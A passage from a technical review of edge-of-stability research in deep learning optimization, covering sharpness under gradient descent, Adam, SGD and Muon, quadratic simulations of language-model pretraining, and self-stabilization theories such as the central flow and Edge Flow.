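With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness typically drops near the end of training. In a two-class problem, the second derivative of this loss with respect to the network's output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. This factor multiplies the Gauss–Newton term of the Hessian, so the curvature shrinks as p approaches 1. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, which does not contain this factor, kept rising while the sharpness fell.

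The learning rate also affects whether an experiment shows any sharpening. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, including several kinds of momentum, and with learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upward. They compared the runs by effective learning rate, which is η times the total weight the optimizer eventually gives to each gradient. For Polyak momentum with β = 0.9, the effective rate is 10η. On this scale, the optimizers' sharpness curves nearly coincided until they approached the edge of stability. The optimizer then determined where each curve levelled off.

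The sharpness ended below its initial value at the lowest effective rates and above it in a middle range. At the highest rates, it was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected at the edge of stability. Lee and Lee treat these as separate regimes, but every run had 200,000 steps, so runs with tiny learning rates covered only the beginning of the gradient-flow path. At η = 10⁻⁷, 200,000 steps of plain gradient descent cover 0.02 units of gradient-flow time. The fall in sharpness at low rates may therefore be the same initial dip that Cohen and colleagues saw.

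These measurements establish when sharpening occurs, but they do not explain why lowering a network's loss tends to raise its sharpness.

### What the quadratic model predicts correctly

To see what happens at the threshold, Cohen and colleagues trained the 5,000-image network at η = 0.01, paused when the sharpness reached 200, and recorded the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. When they resumed, the weights began to oscillate along that eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic loss. At first the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably, and the loss kept falling until it spiked after about 215 steps.

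Under the quadratic approximation, the oscillation would have grown without limit. In the real network, the weights did not diverge, and the loss resumed its uneven decline. The quadratic model correctly predicts when the instability begins and in which direction, but is reliable only while the oscillation is small.

How long this takes depends on how far the sharpness exceeds the threshold. If the sharpness is 1% above 2/η, the multiplier is −1.02 and the oscillation grows tenfold in about 116 steps. A forecast can then be accurate for a few hundred steps but wrong about the rest of training. Higher-order terms, which the next section examines, stop the growth.

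The quadratic model also predicts how momentum changes the stability threshold. When Cohen and colleagues trained with Polyak or Nesterov momentum, the sharpness rose to the threshold given earlier for that method and levelled off there. Theories that assume the sharpness stays below the threshold cannot explain this behavior, nor can convergence proofs in which the loss falls at every step.

### Adaptive optimizers

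Practitioners often train large models with Adam, which gives every weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average, plus a small constant. These divisors form a diagonal matrix P, called the preconditioner.

For a single weight with divisor p, the step size is η/p, so plain gradient descent is stable if λ/p is less than 2/η. With many weights, the relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). Adam also averages recent gradients, giving the newest one a weight of 1 − β₁. This changes the threshold to

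(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η at the usual setting β₁ = 0.9. The earlier figure for Polyak momentum was 3.8/η because that method gives the newest gradient a weight of 1, which makes its effective learning rate ten times as large.

Adam's preconditioner changes with the gradients, so Adam is nonlinear even on a quadratic loss, and an eigenvalue need not determine its stability. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) therefore begins with a simpler optimizer, "frozen Adam". The researchers retrained a network from the start with the preconditioner fixed at its value from the middle of an earlier Adam run. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there.

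Ordinary Adam reached the same threshold across several learning rates and values of β₁, and even when the preconditioner adapted quickly. At extremely small learning rates, however, it sometimes stopped short. Eight related methods also settled at or just above their own thresholds.

With frozen Adam, the sharpness mostly stopped rising at the edge, but with ordinary Adam it kept growing even after the preconditioned sharpness levelled off. Cohen and colleagues traced this to a repeating cycle. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses the threshold, the weights oscillate and the gradients become large. The larger gradients increase the divisors in P, which lowers the preconditioned sharpness and ends the instability. If all the divisors doubled, for example, the preconditioned sharpness would halve without any change in the Hessian, and the sharpness could then double before Adam became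 unstable again.

At a larger learning rate, the instability ended with the weights moving to a region of lower curvature instead. Adam's settings therefore affect how strongly stability limits the sharpness. In experiments with a residual network on CIFAR-100, smaller learning rates and faster-adapting preconditioners led to sharper solutions. When Adam and momentum took about the same number of steps to train a network, Adam generally found a much sharper solution. A minimum that is stable under Adam can thus be too sharp for gradient descent with the same learning rate.

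*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam may be so "forgiving" in practice because momentum raises the stability threshold and the preconditioner adapts.

The preconditioned sharpness levels off at a lower value when batches are smaller. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with Adam, it almost reached the stability threshold of 38/η at the largest of three batch sizes and was lower at the other two. They also trained translation models while gradually raising the learning rate over 40,000 steps, which lowered the threshold. The preconditioned sharpness fell too, closely following the threshold at a batch size of 10,240 and staying slightly below it at 1,024.

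### Batch sharpness in stochastic gradient descent

With SGD, the sharpness usually stays below 2/η and does not always settle at a fixed value. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for another measure of curvature that does settle there. They define batch sharpness as

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[|g|²]

where g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch, and E denotes the average over batches. This is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches that have large gradients. When it equals 2/η, an SGD step leaves the loss on its own batch unchanged on average, to second order.

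Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. At every batch size, the batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there. The sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level, and smaller batches gave lower levels.

A value near 2/η is not enough to establish that curvature limits training. SGD with a fixed learning rate always jitters, even around the minimum of a quadratic loss where it is perfectly stable. Once the average loss is steady, the decrease from following the gradient must balance the increase from the jitter:

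η|∇L|² ≈ ½η²E[gᵀHg]

The ratio E[gᵀHg] / |∇L|², where ∇L and H are the gradient and Hessian of the full training loss, is then close to 2/η whether the curvature is large or small. In the networks, it was near 2/η during most of training, including while the batch sharpness was still rising.

Andreyev and Beneventano therefore tested the two explanations by changing the settings during training. When they raised the learning rate before the batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the jitter grew a little and settled. Once the batch sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size made the loss spike and moved the weights to a flatter region. The sharpness was below both the old and new values of 2/η, so it could not explain the spike. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batches let the batch sharpness start rising again.

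This is good evidence that batch sharpness tracks the onset of instability in these image classifiers, but batch sharpness is not an exact test of stability. In the earlier two-weight model, the two examples have individual curvatures near the hyperbola of 0.4 and 1.6 times the sharpness. With one example per batch, the batch sharpness there is about 1.53 times the sharpness. At η = 0.5, batch sharpness reaches the threshold of 4 when the sharpness is 2.62, but SGD remains stable in mean square up to a sharpness of 2.94.

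Momentum makes the level at which batch sharpness settles depend on batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that it settles near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. At β = 0.9, these are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, a 19-fold difference. The small-batch value is 2 divided by the effective learning rate η/(1 − β), as if momentum only made the steps longer. With large batches, momentum also damps the oscillation, as it does on a quadratic loss.

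### How far noise lowers the sharpness

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive a formula for the gap between the sharpness under SGD and 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. A step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy) and adds noise with variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradients along that eigenvector. For the average of x² to stay constant, the multiplication has to shrink x enough to offset the noise. This requires a negative y, and for small y the balance is

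−2ηy · E[x²] ≈ η²σ²

The oscillation itself pushes the sharpness down, and E[x²] settles where this effect cancels progressive sharpening. Liao and colleagues show that this happens at E[x²] = 2α/ρ. Here α is the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and ρ is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient, leaving out its component along the eigenvector. Substituting this value gives

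gap = ηρσ² / (4α)

The gap vanishes without noise. Since averaging over a larger batch reduces σ², it should be roughly inversely proportional to the batch size.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap below the full-batch value scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27, compared with the predicted −1. The gap was much larger in a convolutional network, where the sharpness settled at about 131 with batches of 50 and 202 with full batches.

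The experiments support the predicted trend more strongly than the formula's numerical values, which are sensitive to how one measures α. The derivation assumes moderate noise, approximately constant coefficients, and a largest eigenvalue well separated from the rest.

Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law between the gap and the batch size across their networks. When they added noise to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness stayed well below 2/η if the noise came from randomly reweighting the examples, but not if it was Gaussian noise that was the same in all directions or independent for each weight. They conclude that variation in the Hessian between batches matters, while the formula includes only variation in the gradient. The Gaussian noise may also have been too weak along the sharpest direction to produce the gap that Liao and colleagues predict.

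### Muon and other optimizers

Muon, an optimizer increasingly used for language models, changes the step more radically. It takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix's gradient, UΣVᵀ, and replaces the gradient with UVᵀ. This sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the step no longer shrinks as the gradient does. Practical versions approximate UVᵀ and add momentum.

Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, worked out the preconditioner that Muon implicitly applies and measured the preconditioned sharpness on CIFAR-10. The sharpness exceeded the threshold that limits methods such as Adam, yet training remained stable. They leave Muon's exact stability boundary open.

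One possible reason is that the preconditioned sharpness measures steps in the wrong geometry. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalized sharpness using the measure of length that suits each optimizer, which for Muon is the step's largest singular value. The paper reports progressive sharpening followed by oscillation around or above 2/η for several such methods, including a simplified Muon without momentum or random batches.

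For methods with steps of fixed length, the measure also divides by the size of the gradient. With a single weight and the loss ½λx², simplified Muon always moves x by η toward zero. The normalized generalized sharpness is λ/|λx| = 1/|x|, which rises as x approaches zero and equals 2/η when x alternates between η/2 and −η/2. A rise to 2/η can therefore come from a shrinking gradient alone, since the Hessian here is the constant λ.

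When gradient descent on one weight is at the edge of stability, ηλ = 2, a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses that step, and the multiplier has modulus 1. These three effects do not always occur together in other settings. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, measured whether the first two do in language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights, trained with Muon without momentum.

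Before the normalized generalized sharpness approached 2/η, the 130-million-weight runs had already reached the point where a step leaves the expected loss unchanged. Successive steps were still far from reversing each other, though less so with larger batches. In the 22- and 130-million-weight models, raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first and still lower the final validation loss, so the sign of the immediate change in loss was a poor guide to which learning rate was better.

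Even for older optimizers, the edge can differ considerably from the theoretical threshold. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with full batches and divided the measured curvature by the threshold for each optimizer. A ratio of 1 would match the theory exactly.

| Optimizer | Measured curvature divided by threshold |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62, rising with the learning rate |
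| Polyak momentum | 0.95 |
| Adam | 0.96 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | 0.97 |
| AdaGrad | up to 21.07 |

The values for Polyak momentum, Adam and AdamW are medians over all learning rates tested. AdaGrad, which divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, had a ratio of 1.42 at η = 0.01 and 21.07 at η = 0.1. Cohen and colleagues had earlier found that AdaGrad settled around its threshold, so the size of the offset may depend on the learning rates and the network.

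Lee and Lee argue that the optimizer need not move along the direction of largest curvature. They propose measuring curvature along the step it actually takes. If u is the update before multiplication by η, the change in loss is

ΔL = η(∇L·u)(ζ − 1)

where ζ compares the increase in loss due to curvature with the decrease that the gradient alone would produce. The median of ζ was at most about 1 for all the optimizers. But this equation is an identity, so for a step along which the gradient predicts a decrease, ζ is below 1 exactly when the loss falls. A value near 1 means that curvature cancels most of the expected progress. It does not independently predict whether later steps will diverge.

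### Simulating a frozen quadratic in language-model training

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) extends it to OLMo-2 language models with up to 7 billion weights. It uses critical sharpness, a measure that takes less compute, and finds progressive sharpening and behavior like the edge of stability at that scale.

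Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, test the quadratic approximation directly. They stop at a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, and replace the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation around the checkpoint's weights. They continue training on these approximations and compare the result with the real run. If ε is the displacement from the checkpoint, the simulated gradient on a batch is g + H_Bε, where the gradient g and the Hessian H_B are fixed at their checkpoint values. The simulation also freezes Adam's preconditioner but lets the momentum evolve.

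They applied this test to over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. Most runs used AdamW on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The quadratic simulation failed in two ways, which had different causes.

Any direction with negative curvature makes the simulation diverge, whatever the learning rate. Cai and colleagues found a negative eigenvalue at many checkpoints throughout training. After the initial warm-up, its magnitude was less than a tenth of the largest positive eigenvalue. They call this combination the "edge of convexity". For AdamW, these are eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, with a small constant added for weight decay.

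Even weak negative curvature soon makes the quadratic forecast diverge, although real training remained stable at these checkpoints. Suppose plain gradient descent runs with the sharpness at 2/η and the most negative eigenvalue is a twentieth of that size. Each step then multiplies a displacement in that eigenvalue's direction by 1.1, so it grows tenfold in about 24 steps. Halving the learning rate extends this to about 47 steps but does not prevent the divergence.

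Measuring the negative eigenvalue on a single batch exaggerates its size. Suppose one batch has curvatures 3 and −1 along two axes, and another has −1 and 3 along the same two axes. Each has an eigenvalue of −1, but their average has curvature 1 in both directions. Cai and colleagues found that the most negative eigenvectors of different batches were nearly perpendicular, while the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues were similar. The same bias may have contributed to the large negative eigenvalues that Granziol found on a small text sample but not on a larger one.

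To avoid it, they repeatedly multiply a vector by the Hessian, using a fresh batch each time, so that the vector grows along directions of negative curvature. They add a positive constant to every eigenvalue and search for the smallest constant that stops the growth. This constant estimates the size of the most negative eigenvalue of the average Hessian.

To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Cai and colleagues then add just enough curvature in every direction to cancel the negative eigenvalue. They repeat the simulation with learning rates above and below the one in use, using the same sequence of batches each time. The critical learning rate is the lowest at which the weights move beyond a set distance from the checkpoint within a fixed number of steps.

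In one example, the corrected simulation remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, while the real run was stable at all three. Cai and colleagues define the edge of stability by this closeness between the actual and critical learning rates. For full-batch gradient descent, their definition reduces to the original condition that the sharpness is near 2/η. Batch sharpness instead reduces to the curvature along the gradient, which may be less than the sharpness.

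The correction also raises the largest eigenvalue, which lowers the estimated critical learning rate. For full-batch gradient descent, the reduction is at most about 9% if the negative curvature is no more than a tenth as large as the positive.

At many checkpoints, across all model sizes, the critical learning rate was close to the one in use. Unlike negative curvature, this condition was not always present. With small batches, the corrected simulations stayed bounded at every learning rate tested, except early in training. Across five datasets, the edge of stability appeared at larger batch sizes when training could also use larger batches without a noticeable loss in quality. The learning rate, weight decay and Adam's averaging changed along with the batch size in these runs, so the effect does not come from batch size alone.

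Lowering the learning rate could also move training away from the edge. After a moderate drop, the critical learning rate sometimes fell until it met the new learning rate, much as the sharpness rose to its new threshold in the 2021 experiment. If the drop was large enough, the critical rate stayed well above the learning rate for the rest of the run. So a language model trained with the usual learning rate decay may finish in a region where the corrected quadratic is stable.

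When the learning rate was too high, the corrected quadratic diverged even though training continued. A wider gap between the critical learning rate and the rate in use still coincided with worse training. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical rate averaged about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was higher than at lower peak rates.

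## Why training at the edge does not diverge

In neural network training, a growing oscillation lowers the curvature that caused it, through the third derivatives of the loss. The quadratic model leaves out these derivatives, so on a quadratic loss an oscillation that starts to grow never stops growing.

### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived the effect for smooth losses in general. Let S be the sharpness at a reference point θ, u the corresponding unit eigenvector, and p the displacement of the weights from θ along u. Expanding the gradient to one order more than usual gives

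∇L(θ + pu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + pSu + ½p²∇S(θ)

The first term is the ordinary gradient at θ. The term pSu makes the weights oscillate, because a gradient step multiplies p by 1 − ηS, which is close to −1 at the edge of stability. The last term, which the quadratic model lacks, contains ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. This is because S = uᵀHu, and its gradient consists of third derivatives of the loss taken twice along u. The eigenvector u also turns as the weights move, but this doesn't change S to first order because u maximizes uᵀHu among unit vectors.

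The term pSu changes sign at every step, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The last term accumulates, because p² is positive on both sides of θ. Every step therefore includes a small gradient descent step on the sharpness, with learning rate ½ηp².

Two quantities from the formula that Liao and colleagues derived for SGD describe how S changes: α = −∇L·∇S, the rate at which gradient flow raises the sharpness, and ρ = |∇S|². In the simplest case, ∇L and ∇S both lie in directions of zero curvature, and one step gives

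p → (1 − ηS)p

S → S + η(α − ½ρp²)

While p is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, p grows exponentially. When p² exceeds 2α/ρ, the sharpness starts to fall, but p keeps growing until the sharpness is back below 2/η. Then p shrinks, its effect on the sharpness fades, and progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again. After a change of variables, the equations for p and the sharpness become the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predator and prey populations.

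For small learning rates, Damian and colleagues approximate the cycle by differential equations, under which the quantity

r − ln r + (S − 2/η)²/α, with r = ρp²/(2α)

stays constant. From it one can work out how far the sharpness overshoots. Suppose η = 0.01, so the threshold is 200, and gradient flow would raise the sharpness by 0.05 per step. If p is a hundredth of its balance value √(2α/ρ) when the sharpness reaches 200, the sharpness peaks at about 206.4. If p is a ten-thousandth of that value, the peak is about 209.3. Even a very faint oscillation is enough to stop the rise soon after the threshold.

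Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to a constrained path. Each step on this path is an ordinary gradient step followed by a projection back onto the set of weights where S is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along u. The loss falls at every step on the constrained path, while the oscillation adds about p²/η to the loss of the actual weights. The actual loss can therefore rise on some steps and still fall over longer stretches.

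The proof assumes that α is positive, that only one eigenvalue reaches the threshold, and that fourth derivatives and interactions with other directions are small. It covers only a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). A small cycle takes about 4.4/(η√α) steps, or 200 in the numerical example, so the guarantee does not extend over a whole training run. Damian and colleagues note that the proof does not establish convergence.

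The predictions held for longer in experiments, which used a fully connected and a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer trained on a sentiment dataset. The full version of the equations, which includes curvature in the other directions, closely tracked the loss and the sharpness. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled near the balance value. With logistic loss, the fourth derivatives were sometimes too large for the assumptions, and the predictions needed a further correction. The motion also became much more erratic once several eigenvalues had reached the threshold.

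### The central flow

Predicting every oscillation may be unnecessary if the aim is to know where training goes. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, model the average path instead. Averaging the expanded gradient over the oscillation removes the term pSu and leaves

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here w is the local average of the weights, t is the number of steps, and σ² is the average of p². This equation is called the central flow.

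The equation needs a value for σ². In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η once it gets there, so Cohen and colleagues choose the σ² that keeps it exactly there. Under the flow, the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½ρσ²). Setting this to zero gives

σ² = 2α/ρ

which is the balance value from the two-variable cycle. Substituting it back removes from ∇L its component along ∇S, so the weights slide along the surface where the sharpness equals 2/η. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the weights leave the edge.

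When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, the covariance matrix of the oscillations, Σ, replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues require that no eigenvalue rises past 2/η, that the oscillations lie only along eigenvectors at the threshold, and that Σ is a valid covariance matrix. These conditions determine Σ uniquely, but finding it means solving a constrained optimization problem at each step.

"Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows" tests the central flow on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The largest Hessian eigenvalue reached the stability threshold, 2/η = 200, at about step 2,900, and a second one reached it at about step 3,600. The distance between gradient descent and the central flow stayed small, while the distance to gradient flow kept growing. The individual oscillations looked erratic, but their smoothed variance closely matched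 the central flow's prediction. Adding σ²/η to the loss on the central flow also reproduced the smoothed training loss. The flow was similarly accurate for several other architectures.

The approximation gets worse at large learning rates. On some problems, higher-order terms make the predicted Σ slightly wrong, and the error accumulates. Large spikes in the loss can also make the approximation inaccurate. Cohen and colleagues found both problems more often with cross-entropy than with squared loss. All these tests used full batches.

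In the central flow, a larger learning rate η moves the weights faster but confines them to a region with lower curvature. Within that region, the loss along the flow never rises, although it falls more slowly than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

The derivation of the central flow assumes that the sharpness stays at 2/η, so the flow cannot by itself explain why the sharpness stays there. The feedback between p and S explains that. Cohen and colleagues describe their averaging argument as informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later derived the central flow as a limit of gradient descent, under the assumption that the weights move in a sharp valley. It also extended the feedback equations to several eigenvalues and explained why the oscillations persist in that case.

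### Edge Flow and Rod Flow

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, obtains the control of sharpness as a result instead of imposing it. Edge Flow follows the centre w of the oscillation, its direction u and its size p. The direction turns toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the other two equations are

dw/dt = −½[∇L(w + pu) + ∇L(w − pu)]

dp/dt = (S(w) − 2/η)p

with t now the number of steps times η. The centre follows the average gradient at the two ends of the oscillation. To second order in p, this average is ∇L + ½p²∇S, so a larger oscillation pushes the centre toward lower sharpness, as before.

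Since p takes time to grow, the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then oscillates around it. The central flow adjusts σ² instantly, so it doesn't capture this behavior. Marion compared Edge Flow with the central flow on a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images. Both stayed close to gradient descent, and even closer to each other, but only Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot. This difference seems to have little effect on where training ends up.

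*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) had earlier used the same equation for the centre, with a small correction for the finite step. It treats two successive sets of weights as the ends of a rod and derives equations for the rod's centre and extent.

| Model | What sets the size of the oscillation | When the sharpness reaches 2/η | Work per simulated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | The requirement that no eigenvalue exceeds 2/η | It stops there | Top eigenvectors and a constrained optimization problem |
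| Rod Flow | A differential equation using the gradients at both ends | Regis and Chewi start the model after the turbulent onset | Gradients, Hessian-vector products and updates to a low-rank matrix |
| Edge Flow | A differential equation with growth rate S − 2/η | It overshoots and then oscillates | Two gradients and one Hessian-vector product |

Edge Flow suggests two ways to soften the loss spikes that occur when training first reaches the edge. In a small network trained on 400 images, a larger initial p reduced both the overshoot and the spike, as expected from the conserved quantity above. Moving the centre in smaller steps, while keeping the threshold at 2/η, also suppressed the spike. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the top eigenvector in large-scale training, but has not tested this. No proof yet bounds the error between Marion's equations and gradient descent.

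### The exact effect in the two-weight model

In the two-weight model, one can follow the fall in curvature without any approximation. Let D = x² − y². Gradient flow conserves D, because the rates of change of x² and y² are equal. For gradient descent, write e = xy − 1 for the error. One step takes x to x − ηey and y to y − ηex. Squaring and subtracting gives

D → D(1 − η²e²)

The first-order terms cancel, and what remains depends on e², so the magnitude of D falls at every step where 0 < |e| < √2/η.

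D determines the sharpness at the end of training. At a minimum xy = 1, so (x² + y²)² = D² + 4 and the sharpness is

√(D² + 4)

Each oscillation across the hyperbola therefore moves the weights toward flatter minima. At η = 0.5, the stability threshold 2/η is 4, so the weights can settle only where |D| is at most √12, or about 3.46.

At the starting point (2, 0.6) from the beginning of the report, D is 3.64. Gradient flow would keep this value and converge to a minimum with sharpness 4.15, which is unstable for gradient descent at η = 0.5. Gradient descent at this learning rate multiplies D by 0.99 in the first step and by a similar factor in each of the next few, and D drops below 3.46 after four steps. The error peaks at a magnitude of about 0.25 one step later and then dies out. The weights converge near (1.85, 0.54), where D is about 3.12 and the sharpness 3.70. Both values end somewhat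 below their thresholds because D keeps falling until the oscillation has faded.

The run from (2.5, 0.41) has larger errors but follows the same rule. D starts at about 6.1, and the errors reduce it to about −0.02 within eight steps, which is why the run ends near (−1, −1), one of the two flattest minima.

The identity also agrees with the general theory. When the weights are a small distance p from a minimum with sharpness λ, the error is about p√λ. At the edge, η = 2/λ, so one step lowers D by 2ηp²D. A step of −½ηp²∇S along the hyperbola lowers D by the same amount.

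In the model, nothing keeps raising the sharpness along the minima, so the weights go through one episode of oscillation and then converge. Progressive sharpening in a typical network can repeatedly bring the weights back to the threshold.

### A period-doubling bifurcation

The fall in D takes time, and meanwhile something has to keep the oscillation from growing too large. Gan studies this with bifurcation theory, which describes how a dynamical system changes qualitatively as a parameter crosses a critical value. At ηλ = 2, the multiplier in the steepest direction is −1. Just past this value, a map can acquire a stable cycle that alternates between two points. This change is called a period-doubling, or flip, bifurcation.

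Whether the cycle is stable depends on higher derivatives. Consider one weight with loss f, at a displacement s from a minimum where ηf″ = 2. The gradient is f″s + ½f‴s² + ⅙f⁗s³ to third order. Applying the update twice takes s to

s − 2cs³, where c = (η/6)[3(f‴)²/f″ − f⁗]

The displacement shrinks if c is positive and grows if c is negative. The condition for a stable oscillation is therefore

3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ > 0

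Gan's printed one-weight expression leaves out the square on f‴, although the definition of product-stability in the same paper includes it.

If ηf″ exceeds 2 by a small amount μ, growth and shrinkage balance at s² = μ/c. The double-well loss (u² − 1)²/4 provides a check. At u = 1, its second, third and fourth derivatives are 2, 6 and 6, so c is 8 when η = 1. At η = 1.05, μ is 0.1 and the predicted amplitude s is about 0.11. This matches Farid's example, where u alternates between about 0.87 and 1.09.

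The condition also holds for binary cross-entropy with a target probability q strictly between 0 and 1. In terms of the network's output score, its left side at the minimum is q²(1 − q)²[2 − 6q(1 − q)], which is always positive. But the condition fails for f(s) = s²/2 + s⁴/4, where f‴ = 0 and f⁗ = 6 at the minimum. Gradient descent on that loss diverges from every nonzero starting point when η ≥ 2, so leaving the quadratic region does not guarantee that the iterates will stop growing.

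For the two-weight model, take a minimum with sharpness λ = x² + y² and move a distance s along the normal direction (y, x). The loss is exactly

½λs² + s³/√λ + s⁴/(2λ²)

The second, third and fourth derivatives at s = 0 are λ, 6/√λ and 12/λ². There is only one normal direction, so the one-weight formula applies, and it gives

c = 16η/(x² + y²)²

This is positive at every minimum. Gan's formula for losses of the form f(xy) gives the same result if we square both f‴ and the denominator of the last term, x² + y².

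On a continuum of minima, Gan combines this oscillation with drift in the tangent direction. Over two steps, the weights move along the manifold by −ηp² times the tangential part of ∇S, toward lower sharpness. Gan proves that gradient descent converges to a point on the manifold if it starts close enough to a minimum θ* and η equals exactly 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness at θ*. The theorem requires:

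- continuous fourth derivatives of the loss
- a unique largest Hessian eigenvalue at every minimum on the manifold
- the Morse–Bott condition, which rules out zero eigenvalues in normal directions
- a positive coefficient c at θ*
- a nonzero tangential component of ∇S at θ*

In the two-weight model, these conditions hold everywhere on the hyperbola except at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where D is zero and there is no drift. At a minimum with sharpness 4 and η = 0.5, an error of 0.2 would shrink by about 1% over two steps if D stayed fixed. But each step also lowers D by 1%, which reduces the size of the multiplier by about 0.015. These reductions accumulate, so the drift soon does more to end the oscillation than the cubic term in the normal direction.

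The theorem allows starting points on both sides of the threshold, but it is local and describes the end of training. An earlier paper by Gan proves convergence from regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, but only for losses that depend on the product of two weights. Gan cites measurements in which c was positive for fully connected networks, but no theory yet explains why.

### Losses that grow more slowly than a quadratic

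A loss that flattens out away from the minimum can also contain the oscillation. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, looked for this in three image classifiers. They trained each with gradient descent until the loss had almost stopped falling, then measured the loss along a line in the gradient direction. Near the lowest point on this line, the loss was convex but grew more slowly than a quadratic, which they call subquadratic growth.

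Ma and colleagues prove what follows from it for one weight. Suppose the loss f is symmetric about its minimum at 0, and its curvature is positive but falls steadily to zero with distance. If η is above 2/f″(0), gradient descent from almost every starting point approaches a cycle between two points s and −s, where

ηf′(s) = 2s

For f(s) = ln cosh s, the curvature at the minimum is 1. With a learning rate of η = 3, the quadratic model predicts that the displacement doubles at every step. On the actual loss, the weight s ends up alternating between about 1.29 and −1.29.

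They extend the result to sums of such functions along perpendicular directions. For a broader class of losses, including some non-convex ones, they prove that gradient descent stays bounded at any learning rate, though it can move chaotically within the bounded region. These theorems hold even when the weights start far from a minimum, but they require the loss to grow subquadratically everywhere. Ma and colleagues point out that real network losses have this property only within a limited region.

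Training inputs of different sizes can produce this shape. In a simplified version of their example, each input a contributes a²w² to the loss when |w| is below 1/a, and 1 beyond that. With two inputs, 1 and 10, the average loss has curvature 101 for |w| below 0.1, but only 1 between 0.1 and 1. The large input creates a narrow, steep well inside the small input's wide, shallow one. With many inputs of different sizes, the curvature falls more gradually.

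For a symmetric loss, f‴ is zero at the minimum, and Gan's condition reduces to f⁗ < 0, which is subquadratic growth to leading order. Without symmetry, the oscillation can be stable even when f⁗ is not negative. Along the normal line in the two-weight model, the average of the loss at s and −s is ½λs² + s⁴/(2λ²), which grows faster than a quadratic. The oscillation remains stable because the cubic term shifts its centre toward the flatter side. Subquadratic growth is therefore enough to explain self-stabilization in some cases, but is not necessary for it.

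### Does the loss budget force the sharpness to 2/η?

These accounts start with the weights near the threshold or near a minimum. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, argues that they leave open why training reaches 2/η from arbitrary starting points, and proposes an answer based on an exact identity. Let dₖ be the step taken at time k and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along that step. Adding up the changes in loss over K steps gives

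Σ|dₖ|²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

where the sum runs over the K steps, and L₀ and L_K are the losses at the start and the end. The right-hand side cannot exceed twice the initial loss if the loss is never negative. If the squared steps add up to a much larger number relative to this bound, the average of rₖ, weighted by squared step length, must be close to 2/η.

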